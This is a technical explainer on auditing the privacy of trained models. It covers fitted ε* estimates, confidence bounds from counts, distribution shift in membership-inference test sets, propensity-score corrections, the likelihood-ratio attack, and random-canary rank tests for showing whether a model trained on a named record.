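Suppose the two fitted curves have a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.5 apart, and δ = 10⁻⁵. These are the curves of μ-GDP with μ = 0.5, so the conversion formula from earlier gives ε\* ≈ 1.99. The maximum occurs at an FPR of about one in 88,000.

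The held-out set for Adult has 16,280 records. On average, 0.2 of them would fall past that threshold, so the auditor would most likely see none. About three of the 32,561 training records would fall past it.

The next table shows what happens at less extreme thresholds. The last column uses counts instead of the fitted curve for the FPR. It takes the expected number of held-out records past the threshold, rounded to a whole number, and replaces the measured FPR with its upper 95% confidence limit. The TPR needs no such limit if the auditor has all the training losses. (For the example, its value comes from the curve.)

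| FPR | TPR | ε from the fitted curves | Held-out records past the threshold | ε that the counts support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 0.78 | 1,628 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 1.22 | 163 | 1.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.57 | 16 | 1.17 |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 1.85 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0011% | 0.0093% | 1.99 | 0.2 | none |

The fitted value keeps rising as the threshold gets stricter, while the value the counts support peaks at about 1.2 and then falls sharply. The difference between 1.2 and 1.99 depends on the assumption that the normal curve is still accurate four standard deviations from its centre.

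A smaller δ makes this worse. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and the same two curves, ε\* rises to about 2.25, and the maximum moves to an FPR of about one in a million. Keeping δ far below 1/n, as is usually advised, therefore tends to put the maximum at an FPR too low to estimate from the data.

### What the counts can prove

If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false positives among N held-out records is (1 − p)^N, which equals 5% when p is about 3/N. So an auditor who sees no false positives can say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 3/N, which is 0.018% for Adult. That is higher than the TPR of 0.0093% in the last row of the table, so the counts in that row don't establish that the TPR exceeds the FPR.

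With N held-out records, a membership test therefore can't prove an ε above ln(N/3), even if it identifies every training record. For N = 16,280, this limit is 8.6, and it falls to about 4.0 if the test identifies only 1% of the training records.

No such cap applies at high losses, where the test identifies non-members. An auditor with all the training losses knows the highest one exactly. If the held-out sample shows that, say, 1% of the population has a higher loss, then no finite ε satisfies the repaired definition.

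The bounds in the table also assume that the auditor picked the threshold in advance, so reporting the best of the five rows reintroduces selection bias. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated this mistake with normally distributed scores and a claimed confidence of 95%. For μ = 2, the share of audits in which the reported bound was above the true value rose from 1.8% with 100 samples per group to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

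The corrections used in audits of algorithms work here too, and there are others:

- The auditor can choose the threshold on separate data, as in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a different kind of algorithm.
- The auditor can divide the allowed error among a fixed list of thresholds. With the five in the table, each upper limit must hold with 99% confidence instead of 95%, and the best bound falls from 1.17 to 1.04. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) combines both ideas: it takes the list of thresholds from separate calibration data, then divides the allowed error among all the thresholds and both error rates.
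- The auditor can use a margin that covers every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one, which is √(ln 20/(2N)) at 95% confidence. For 16,280 records this adds 0.96 percentage points to every measured FPR. At an FPR of 10% that hardly matters, but at 0.1% it swamps the measurement. The best bound in the example is then about 0.75.
- Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a fourth method as a reasonable default. The auditor cuts the data into five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and calculates a bound on the other four. After doing this for each part in turn, the auditor reports the highest of the five bounds, each calculated with a fifth of the allowed error.

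The single margin for all thresholds requires independent scores. One-run audits can't use it because their canaries all influence the same model. It can be used with a fixed model and a random held-out set, since the held-out losses are then independent draws from the population.

All of these corrections are valid, but they can make the lower bound on ε very small. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues chose a classifier and threshold in advance for each of 20 pairs of people from a set of celebrity photographs, then tested them on unused images. The classifier made no mistakes for 11 pairs, but the lower bound on ε was 0 for all 20. There were only 9 or 10 test images per person, and the allowed error had to cover 40 pairs.

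They recommend labelling every reported epsilon as a diagnostic that depends on a model of the data, an estimate that puts sample values into a valid formula, or a confidence bound. By that standard, the fitted ε\* is a diagnostic. Publishing it next to a count-based bound, along with the threshold used to compute each, would be sensible.

### Results on Adult and Purchase-100

Negoescu and colleagues computed the fitted ε\* for more than 500 models. About half used Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The others used Purchase-100, where the model sorts records with about 600 yes-or-no features into 100 classes. The Purchase-100 training set had 208,731 records, and the held-out set had 102,809.

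They trained some models without privacy for different numbers of *epochs*, or passes through the data. They trained the others using DP-SGD with a proved ε of 1, 3, 10 or 100, and tried 12 combinations of settings for each value of ε. That made 52 configurations for Adult and 51 for Purchase-100, and they trained each one five times on the same split of the data.

On Purchase-100, longer training without privacy raised ε\* much more than it raised accuracy:

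| Epochs | Accuracy on held-out records | ε\* | Largest ratio (e^ε\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 2.48 | 12 |
| 50 | 90.4% | 7.06 | 1,160 |
| 100 | 90.6% | 7.79 | 2,420 |

Training for 100 epochs instead of 50 raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and doubled the largest ratio. The ranking makes sense, since a model that trains for longer overfits more.

The exact values are harder to trust. If Negoescu and colleagues used the same δ for ε\* as for private training, 1/(n log n), it was about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. Two fitted curves of equal width could then give an ε\* of 7.79 only at the edge of the allowed range, where the error rate is about one in 2.6 million. Negoescu and colleagues also report goodness-of-fit tests only for Adult, not for these models, which have the highest values.

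It is also unclear whether the high values mean that an attacker can identify members. Negoescu and colleagues deliberately overfitted the network, training it until it classified every training record correctly. If the 100-epoch model had reached that point, any record it misclassified was certainly not in the training set, and it misclassified 9.4% of the held-out records. So the largest ratio may well be (1 − δ − t)/η, which measures how confidently an attacker can conclude that someone was not in the training set. The paper doesn't report which of the four ratios was largest.

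With private training, ε\* was below 1 in every configuration, even when the proved ε was 100. The highest value without private training was about 7.8, roughly eight times the values with it, so the reduction was about 87%. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction of "up to 800%", but a nonnegative number can't fall by more than 100%.

Some of that reduction came from models that had learned less. Negoescu and colleagues single out three configurations with a proved ε of 100 that had similar values of ε\* but test accuracies ranging from 1% to 72%. Random guessing among 100 classes is right 1% of the time, and a model that has learned nothing can't leak information about its training data. Separating the effect of the noise from the effect of learning less would require comparing private and non-private models with the same accuracy.

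Every model trained on the Adult dataset had an ε\* below 0.3. Private models had lower values than non-private ones trained for five or more epochs. But a non-private model trained for one epoch had a better combination of ε\* and predictive performance than most of the private models, so by this measure stopping early did as much as adding noise.

Differences between the Adult models may also be partly due to chance. For data sets of this size, sampling error in the fitted curves alone can produce an ε\* of about 0.1 for a model that ignores its data. The error bars in the paper don't include this error, because they show only the lowest and highest values among five models that share one split. A new random split would change the held-out sample and could move all five values together.

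Other researchers do not appear to have published any tests or uses of ε\*. But in a 2025 talk, *Quantifying Reidentification Risk for ML Models*, staff at Snap described a similar measure, which uses membership inference attacks to help decide which of a company's models need privacy protection.

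## Choosing non-members when the data was not split at random

Suppose an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same language model, so its true ε is 0. An auditor without a random held-out set uses books from before 2020 as members and books from after 2023, which came out too late for training, as non-members. The model has a low loss on 30% of the older books but on only 10% of the newer ones, which contain many unfamiliar names and topics. The ratio is 3, so ε\* is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, even though the model contains no information about its training data.

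Cebere and colleagues use these two sets of books to explain *distribution shift*, a difference between members and non-members that is unrelated to training. Someone could sort the books correctly from the text alone, without running the model.

### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this with eight published test sets for membership attacks on large models. They guessed membership from the records alone and beat the best published attack on all eight. Four of the results were:

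| Members / non-members | FPR | TPR of best published attack | TPR without any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 / from 2023 onwards | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books added to Project Gutenberg before / after February 2019 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Web image captions in English / machine-translated into English | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific preprints from February 2023 / March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

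For the Wikipedia pages, checking only whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52% of members. A classifier based on which words appeared identified additional members.

Careful matching didn't solve the problem. The members and non-members in the Gutenberg set were all books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book, so some links ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even when Das and colleagues ignored the formatting, they identified 16.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. The captions in the caption set were chosen so that a classifier had difficulty distinguishing members from non-members on average, but some members still contained characters that the translation software never produces.

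These results mean that nobody can tell from these test sets how much of an attack's success came from the model. The models may still leak information, and the shift may not be the only reason the published attacks worked. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for copyright disputes, where a false positive rate measured on later documents is a poor guide to the rate on earlier ones.

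A comparison model can help separate the two effects. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats each test on a model trained on entirely different data. Any success on that model must come from the shift, so only the extra accuracy on the target model counts as evidence that it was trained on the data being tested. However, the two models may react differently to the same shift.

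### Three sources of non-members

A random test split is the best source of non-members, since they then differ from members only by chance. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models that have such a split, such as those trained on the Pile, a text collection with an official test set, or on DataComp, whose creators drew training pools at random from a larger collection. If a developer filtered the pool before training, the auditor has to apply the same filter to the non-members. Most large models have no random test split, and nobody can create one after training.

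A designated test set can also differ systematically from the training set. iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, has a test split from the same cameras as the training photographs, but Cebere and colleagues found that a classifier could still rank a random training photograph above a random test photograph up to 85% of the time. The collection also contains bursts of nearly identical frames. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the model may have a low loss on both, and the audit can miss memorisation even when the split is random.

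Data from after the training date can't have been used in training, and the developer can't have added near-copies of it to weaken the audit. But its topics and vocabulary differ from those of the training data, sometimes within weeks. Preprints from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to one conference.

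The third source is a generator that imitates the training data. Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *PANORAMIA* for auditors who know only some of the training records, such as a hospital that contributed to a shared model. The auditor trains a generator on some of the known members, then trains two classifiers to tell the remaining known members from the generator's imitations. The *baseline* receives only the record, while the *attack* also receives the target model's loss on it.

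Kazmi and colleagues call a generator c-close if its probability of producing any given record is at least e^(−c) times that record's probability in the real data. If the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to show a real record or a generated one, the record alone gives odds of at most e^c to 1 that it is real. Also seeing a model trained with an ε-differentially private algorithm can raise the odds to at most e^(c+ε) to 1. The baseline's success therefore gives a lower bound on c, and the attack's success gives a lower bound on c + ε. PANORAMIA's result is the second bound minus the first, or zero if the difference is negative.

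| Model | Bound on c | Bound on c + ε | PANORAMIA's result | One-run audit with real non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 20 epochs | 2.44 | 2.76 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Image classifier, 100 epochs | 2.44 | 3.60 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| GPT-2 language model, 37 epochs | 3.62 | 3.85 | 0.22 | 2.82 |
| GPT-2 language model, 150 epochs | 3.62 | 6.02 | 2.40 | 5.73 |

The difference is not a lower bound on ε, as Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge. For the image classifier trained for 100 epochs, the true c could be 3.60, in which case the same data would be consistent with ε = 0. The difference also depends on how good the baseline is. Kazmi and colleagues gave theirs an extra input, the loss of a helper model trained on generated data, which raised the bound on c by up to 1.19 for images. Without that input, the estimated leakage would have been higher by the same amount.

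The attack can also be too weak. For an image classifier trained privately with ε = 1, it gave a bound of only 1.41, compared with 2.44 for the baseline, even though the attack had all the baseline's information and more.

### Measuring the shift with propensity scores

Cebere and colleagues accept non-members from any of these sources and estimate how much each record's features reveal about membership. The *propensity score* π of a record is the probability that it is a member, given only its features. Suppose an audit set has equal numbers of members and non-members. Novels make up 80% of the members and 20% of the non-members, and all the other records are manuals. A novel then has a propensity score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and a manual has a score of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4.

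Suppose again that the model ignores its data, and that it has a low loss on 30% of novels and 10% of manuals. The TPR is 26% and the FPR is 14%, which gives an ε\* of about 0.62. The auditor can correct this by weighting each non-member by its odds of being a member, which gives each novel a weight of 4 and each manual a weight of 1/4. The weighted non-members then have the same mix of books as the members, so the FPR rises to 26%, equal to the TPR, and the test no longer shows an apparent leak.

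*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* tested a weighting of this kind on CIFAR-10 photographs, with mostly clean images as members and mostly noisy ones as non-members. After weighting, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member about 66% of the time, close to the 65% it achieved with properly matched non-members. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) instead uses the available non-members to learn how attack scores depend on a record's content. It then predicts the scores of non-members that resemble the training data and adds a safety margin for errors in that prediction.

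Weighting corrects the error rates, which is enough to estimate ε\*. Cebere and colleagues want the stronger guarantee of a lower bound, with a stated confidence level, on the privacy parameters of the algorithm that produced the model.

### Correcting the bound

A canary in a one-run audit starts with even odds of being a member. Without a random split, a record's starting odds are π/(1 − π), and seeing a model from an ε-differentially private algorithm can multiply them by at most e^ε. A novel in the example starts with odds of 4 to 1, so its odds after seeing the model are at most 4e^ε to 1.

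The *global correction* treats this as the composition of two mechanisms. One outputs the records' features, which reveal some information about the membership list, and the other outputs the trained model. Their ε values add. If every propensity score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the features contribute at most log 4, or about 1.39, so the auditor calculates the usual one-run bound and subtracts 1.39.

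For example, if 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, the one-run formula gives a bound of 1.83 at 95% confidence, which leaves 0.44 for the algorithm after the penalty. If 750 are right, the formula gives 0.90 and nothing is left. The penalty would be the same even if only a few records had scores as extreme as 0.2 or 0.8 and the rest had scores of 0.5.

The *pointwise correction* avoids this by adjusting each guess separately. The auditor randomly discards some of the correct guesses and counts the discarded ones as wrong. In the version for f-differential privacy, the chance of keeping a correct guess is

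min(π, 1 − π)/max(π, 1 − π).

A correct guess is always kept if the propensity score is 0.5, but only a quarter of the time if the score is 0.8 and about 1% of the time if it is 0.99. Guesses with high scores are kept less often because they are easy to get right without the model.

To see why this works, take a novel with a score of 0.8. A guess about it is right with probability at most 4e^ε/(1 + 4e^ε). Keeping a quarter of the correct guesses reduces this to e^ε/(1 + 4e^ε), which is below the one-run limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The auditor can therefore compare the number of surviving guesses with the ordinary one-run limit. (For a single (ε, δ) pair, Cebere and colleagues use a gentler rule that discards just enough guesses to reach the limit. When testing ε = 0, it keeps 62.5% of the correct guesses on novels, so that calling every novel a member succeeds exactly half the time.)

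Suppose 900 of the 1,000 records have a score of 0.5 and the other 100 have a score of 0.2 or 0.8. The auditor guesses correctly on 670 of the first group and 80 of the second. The global correction gives no bound. The pointwise correction keeps all 670 and, on average, 20 of the 80. With 690 correct guesses out of 1,000, the one-run formula gives ε ≥ 0.62.

### Why one released model can be evidence about the algorithm

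Both corrections use a single released model, but the bound applies to the training algorithm. This requires membership to be random, and Cebere and colleagues assume that the pairs of records and membership labels are independent draws from one distribution. It is as if a biased coin flip had decided whether to train on each record, with the record's propensity score as the probability of inclusion. The confidence level then refers to repeated coin flips and training runs, as it does in a one-run audit.

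A zero-run audit assumes that one record's membership gives no information about another's once their features are known. In a one-run audit, the auditor ensures this by flipping coins to decide membership. The assumption fails if a developer collects whole email threads or bursts of photographs together. Generated non-members can also break it if the auditor trains the generator on the same members that appear in the audit. PANORAMIA avoids this by using separate members to train the generator and to run the audit.

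If members and non-members come from the same distribution and are independent, every record has the same propensity score and no correction is needed. Cebere and colleagues point out that existing one-run audits then apply directly. An auditor with a random held-out set can therefore use the same losses to calculate ε\* for the model and a lower bound on ε for the algorithm.

### When the two groups do not overlap

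The corrections also need *overlap*, meaning that nearly all propensity scores stay away from 0 and 1. If every member is an old book and every non-member is a new one, and the text shows which is which, no method can work. Cebere and colleagues prove this by comparing two algorithms:

- One ignores its data and always returns a model that answers "yes" for old books and "no" for new ones. Its ε is 0.
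- The other returns a model that answers "yes" for old books and also for any book in its training set. It satisfies no finite ε, because adding a new book to the training set changes the answer for that book with certainty.

When the training set contains only old books, both algorithms return the same model. An audit that wrongly flags the first algorithm as not private at most 5% of the time will therefore flag the second at most 5% of the time, although the second provides no privacy.

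Real data can come close to this. Cebere and colleagues considered an audit that used emails from the Enron corpus as members and emails from a spam collection as non-members. Classifiers ranked a random email from one collection above a random email from the other about 98% of the time. The audit would have indicated a large leak without a correction, but the correction reduced the lower bound to 0.

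### Estimating scores that nobody can confirm

Nobody knows the true propensity scores, so the auditor trains a classifier to predict membership from the records. Cebere and colleagues first convert each text or image into a list of numbers with a separate, public model. They don't give the classifier any losses or other outputs from the audited model, because the auditor could then mistake real leakage for distribution shift and correct for it. They also score each record with a classifier that wasn't trained on that record.

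To allow for sampling error, they use the *bootstrap*. They resample the classifier's training data 600 times, retraining the classifier and recalculating the privacy bound each time. They then report the 2.5th percentile of the 600 bounds, which uses half of the allowed 5% error. The other half covers luck in the guesses. The resulting confidence level is approximate and relies on mathematical conditions that nobody can check in practice.

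The bootstrap doesn't protect against a classifier that consistently misses a difference between the groups. Neither does good calibration, meaning that about 70% of the records with a score of 0.7 are members. In a balanced audit set, a classifier that scores every record 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but corrects for none of the difference. Scores that are too extreme are safe, because they only make the privacy bound smaller.

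A sceptic can refute a set of scores by building a better classifier that guesses membership without the audited model, then applying the discarding rule with the original scores. If the remaining guesses are still significantly more accurate than coin flips, the original scores understated the shift. If not, the scores may be right or the sceptic's classifier may be too weak. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the propensity model and the audit data with the result.

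### Three experiments

Cebere and colleagues first tested their method on a case where they knew the true μ. They included each of 20,000 records in a sum at random and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a μ of 2/3. They then added an extra feature to some records as a clue to membership, and step by step made the clue more common and more accurate. This did not change the noisy sum, so the true μ stayed at 2/3.

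Without correction, the supposed lower bound kept rising and eventually passed 2/3. Both corrections kept it below the true value, but the global one soon became too weak to use. The pointwise correction remained informative under moderate shifts. When half the records carried a hint that was right 88% of the time, it would keep about one in seven correct guesses on those records. At the strongest setting, where every record carried a hint that was right 98% of the time, it would keep fewer than 2% of correct guesses.

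For the second experiment, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tried to use PANORAMIA's generated images as non-members. Their propensity classifiers ranked a random real image above a random generated one 92% to 98% of the time, so there was too little overlap. They then generated 104,000 images with a different method and selected 50,000 that matched the real ones in variety and difficulty. This lowered the figure to between 64% and 68%. The corrected bounds on μ varied little between four propensity classifiers:

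| How they trained the image classifier | Corrected lower bound on μ |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network, training only a new final layer | 0.03–0.08 |
| Pretrained network, training only a larger set of new final layers | 0.59–0.65 |
| Pretrained network, training all weights | 0.43–0.51 |
| Training all weights from scratch | 0.58–0.62 |

The uncorrected bounds were substantially larger. An audit with real held-out photographs gave somewhat larger bounds than the corrected ones, and it also showed much less leakage when only the final layer was trained. But Cebere and colleagues selected the generated images by comparing them with real training images, so the non-members weren't strictly independent of the members.

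The third experiment used GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 95,085 short passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model was audited at three points during training. A separate copy of GPT-2-small, trained for the purpose, generated the non-member passages.

| Epochs | Uncorrected lower bound on μ | Corrected, across six propensity classifiers |
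|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

At 150 epochs, the uncorrected value would mean that some attacker's TPR could exceed its FPR by about 65 percentage points. With the lowest corrected value, the gap is about 26 percentage points. The same passages were used at all three points in training, so the shift between members and non-members can't by itself explain why the corrected bound rose as the model overfitted.

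Cebere and colleagues knew the true μ only in the experiment with the noisy sum, so that was the only experiment where they could check whether the bounds were valid. They trained the image and language models without privacy noise, and those algorithms may well satisfy no finite μ. Even the uncorrected bound of 1.856 could therefore be true of the algorithm. It is still poor evidence, because the same calculation could give a positive bound for a model that ignores its data.

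## Asking about one named record

The numbers in the previous sections describe a model or a training algorithm as a whole. Alice is more likely to ask whether a particular model was trained on her record, and a model-wide number such as ε\* can be a poor guide to that.

Suppose a model typically has a loss of 1 on its training records and 1.5 on other records. Alice's record is unusual. Models that haven't trained on it have a loss of about 8 on it, which means they give the right answer a probability of only 0.03%. This model did train on it and partly memorised it, so its loss is 2, a probability of about 14%. A loss so far below 8 is a strong sign of membership, but it is still higher than the typical loss on a non-member, so any threshold that catches Alice's record also labels most non-members as members. In the calculation of ε\*, her record is one of the members that the test misses.

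### Comparing the record with itself

An attacker can notice the drop from 8 to 2 by comparing the model with reference models, as Ye and colleagues did. Carlini and colleagues published the best-known attack of this kind in 2021 and called it the *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA.

They first trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and looked at the losses on individual photographs. Some photographs had a low loss whether or not the model had trained on them, while others had a very low loss if the model had trained on them and a high loss if it had not.

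LiRA works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with Alice's record and half without.
2. For each reference model, the attacker takes the probability p that the model gives to the right answer on Alice's record and converts it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). Neither p nor the loss is close to normally distributed, but this score roughly is.
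3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The attacker calculates the target model's score on the record and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

A loss of 8 corresponds to a score of −8.0, and a loss of 2 to a score of −1.85. Suppose the "without" curve is centred on −8.0 and the "with" curve on −1.85, both with a standard deviation of 2. At the target model's score of −1.85, the "with" curve is about 110 times as high as the "without" curve, so LiRA gives strong evidence of membership where the loss threshold gave none.

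Each of these normal curves describes one record's scores on many models, whereas each curve that auditors fit to compute ε\* describes many records' losses on one model.

A practical drawback of LiRA is that the attacker has to train new models after learning which record to ask about. Carlini and colleagues therefore also tested an offline version, which uses only models trained without the record. The attacker estimates how often such a model would score at least as high as the target. For Alice's record, the fitted curve gives about 0.1%. With 128 reference models, the attacker would probably see no such score, so this estimate depends on the tail of the curve. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

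With 256 reference models, the full attack did much better than the loss rule at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Target model | TPR of the loss rule | TPR of LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 classifier (100 classes of photograph) | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Small GPT-2 trained on WikiText-103 | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The share of correct guesses rose only slightly, from 59.4% for the loss rule to 63.8% for LiRA. LiRA's advantage is that it can identify a few members with confidence.

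A CIFAR-10 model takes about six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about 26 hours in sequence. Nobody can train that many copies of a model that takes weeks on thousands of chips. The quantile method of Liu and colleagues needs only one extra model, but it predicts Alice's non-member scores from similar records instead of measuring them. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) note that earlier evaluations had found attacks on large language models largely ineffective once researchers removed distribution shift.

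Even LiRA's published error rates don't apply to Alice specifically. Carlini and colleagues used the same cut-off on the ratio for every record, so an FPR of 0.1% means the attack wrongly labels 0.1% of all non-members as members. Its error rate on any one record could be much higher or lower.

### Records that resemble a member

A model that has memorised one photograph of Alice may also have an unusually low loss on a second photograph of her that it never saw. Reference models that trained on neither photograph don't solve this problem, because the target's loss on the second will still look low by comparison.

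Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied how often this happens. For each record that an attack had identified as a member, they looked for similar non-members by searching other public datasets, generating new images, and slightly altering non-members until the model's internal representation of them nearly matched that of the member. On these similar non-members, the FPR was up to several thousand times higher than on the dataset as a whole. Earlier evaluations had missed the problem because the members that attacks identify are often unusual, and datasets like CIFAR-10 contain few records similar to them.

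Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an investigator uses an attack to show that a company trained on private records. The company could respond with a long list of similar records that it certainly didn't use and that the attack also labels as members. They compare this with forensic science, where the probability of a chance DNA match accounts for the population group. They also cite tests of examiners who match bullets to guns. The false positive rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the options and 1.5% when it might not be.

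They conclude that existing attacks can reveal that a model memorised a group of similar records, but can't reliably identify which record in the group the model trained on. That is enough for some purposes. For example, if all the photographs in the group show Alice, the attack still reveals that the company used her face.

### A false positive rate that one model cannot supply

Whether a lookalike counts as a mistake depends on what "not trained on Alice's record" means. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers often leave this vague. In their version, a developer collects a dataset that includes the record, flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove it, and trains on what remains. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed the record.

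The FPR is then the probability that the test would label Alice's record a member if the model were trained on only the remaining records. Only the randomness in training varies, as in the game with a fixed record and dataset, the game that corresponds to differential privacy. If the dataset contains a second photograph of Alice, it stays there under both hypotheses, so a low loss that comes from the second photograph counts towards the FPR.

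Measuring this rate requires many models trained without the record. An outsider usually doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway. A single released model is one draw from the distribution of models under either the null hypothesis or the alternative.

A common substitute is to run the test on other records that the model certainly didn't train on, and report how many it labels as members. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this gives a badly wrong result. Suppose models trained without Alice's record have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance in training. Their loss on every other non-member is always 1. The test labels a record as a member if its loss is below 0.5.

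For Alice's record, the true FPR is 1/2. But the test never makes a mistake on the other non-members, so the estimated FPR is 0. A bigger sample doesn't help. With 1,000 other non-members and no false positives, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.3%, but that limit applies to the average FPR over the other non-members, not to the FPR for Alice's record. Someone who relied on it would confidently accuse an innocent developer on evidence no better than a coin flip.

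The substitute can also err in the other direction. With a threshold of 2, the test might label 70% of other non-members as members, even though almost no model trained without Alice's unusual record would have a loss below 2 on it.

This problem is separate from distribution shift, and a random held-out set doesn't remove it. Such a set gives a valid FPR for a record chosen at random, which is all that ε\* needs. But Alice picked her record because it is hers, not at random. One could assume that models treat her record like some group of similar records, but one can't check this with a single model.

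Zhang and colleagues object to using membership inference as proof that a large commercial model was trained on a particular record, for example in a copyright case. They accept it in experiments where researchers control the data and can retrain the model, including audits of differential privacy.

### Drawing the record at random

If the problem is that nobody chose the record at random, a publisher can create one that is random. Before publishing an article, a news site could generate a random nine-digit number and hide it in the page. When the site later gets access to a model, it calculates the model's loss on every possible nine-digit number and ranks the numbers by loss, from lowest to highest. The test outputs "member" if the site's own number is among the lowest k.

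Under the null hypothesis, the FPR of this test is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the size of X. The proof is short:

1. Fix any model that the developer might have trained without the number.
2. If the choice of number had no influence on the model, then every number in X is still equally likely to be the site's number.
3. At most k numbers can be among the lowest k, so the chance that the site's number is one of them is at most k/|X|. (Tied numbers must either share the worst of their ranks or go in random order.)
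4. This holds for every possible model, so it also holds on average over all the models that training could produce.

The site does not need to retrain anything, because the randomness comes from its own draw. The coin flips in a one-run audit serve the same purpose.

Instead of trying all billion numbers, the site can draw 999 alternatives at random and rank its own number among the 1,000. If the developer didn't use the page, each rank is equally likely, so the number has a 0.1% chance of coming first.

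In the earlier example, let X contain 100 records. One of them is the odd record, on which an untrained-on model has a loss of 0 half of the time, and the other 99 always have a loss of 1. Take k = 1 and break ties at random. If the draw picks the odd record, the test gives a false positive 50.5% of the time. If it picks any other record, the figure is 0.5%. The average is

0.01 × 50.5% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 1%,

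which is exactly k/|X|. The test is still unreliable for the odd record. The 1% is a correct error rate for the whole procedure, including the draw, and that is why the owner has to draw the record before training and can't pick it afterwards.

Private training makes this test weak. If the training algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, and the page counts as one record, then including the page can multiply the chance of any rank by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, the site's number comes first among 1,000 with probability at most 0.74%, even if the developer used the page. So if the number comes first, the site has evidence both that the developer used the page and that the claimed ε is wrong.

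### How publishing a text can break the test

The bound of k/|X| requires that the owner draw the record uniformly from X and that the draw affect the model only through the record itself.

Comparing a published article with its earlier drafts, as Pratyush Maini and colleagues have proposed, can violate the assumption of a uniform draw. The final version is usually better edited, so a model may have a lower loss on it without having been trained on it.

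Publishing a text can also influence the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" were equally likely. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia alone, with no text from the books. The model will still have a lower loss on the published text than on the same text about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many articles about Harry Potter. The rank test would therefore almost always give a false positive. To find the true FPR, one would have to rewrite everything that people have since written about the books as if Rowling had picked the other name, and then retrain the model on it.

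Some real evidence has the same problem. In one lawsuit, authors argued that OpenAI must have trained ChatGPT on their books because it could summarise them. But a model could learn to summarise a book from reviews or an encyclopedia article.

A meaningless number hidden in a page's code is much safer, since no one is likely to quote or write about it. But another website might copy the whole page, and the model could learn the number from the copy after the developer had removed the original.

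None of this helps with a text that was published years ago without any random element. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest getting the model to reproduce the text. They treat this as another rank test, in which the real text must rank above every other plausible continuation of a prompt. If all the continuations are about equally likely beforehand, the FPR is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 100 prompts and a billion continuations, that is one in ten million. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but the formula explains why some results are more convincing than others. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, while reproducing several sentences of a news report from a short prompt is strong evidence that the training data contained a copy.

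### Privacy loss at the released output

When the training algorithm adds noise from a known distribution, the curator can also ask about one record by calculating how likely the released output was with that record and without it.

Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, applies differential privacy's condition on every output only to the actual dataset, with and without one named record. In the cholesterol example, noise with a standard deviation of 2 mg/dL gives μ = 1 for the worst possible patient. If Alice's level is only 5 mg/dL above the average of the other 99 patients, her record changes the overall average by 0.05 mg/dL, so her own μ is 0.025. For her, an attacker's TPR could exceed the FPR by at most one percentage point, compared with 38 points in the worst case.

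For linear regression, Wang found that a person has less privacy if their record strongly influences the fitted model and if a model trained on everyone else predicts it badly. Alice's record, with a loss of 8, would count as badly predicted.

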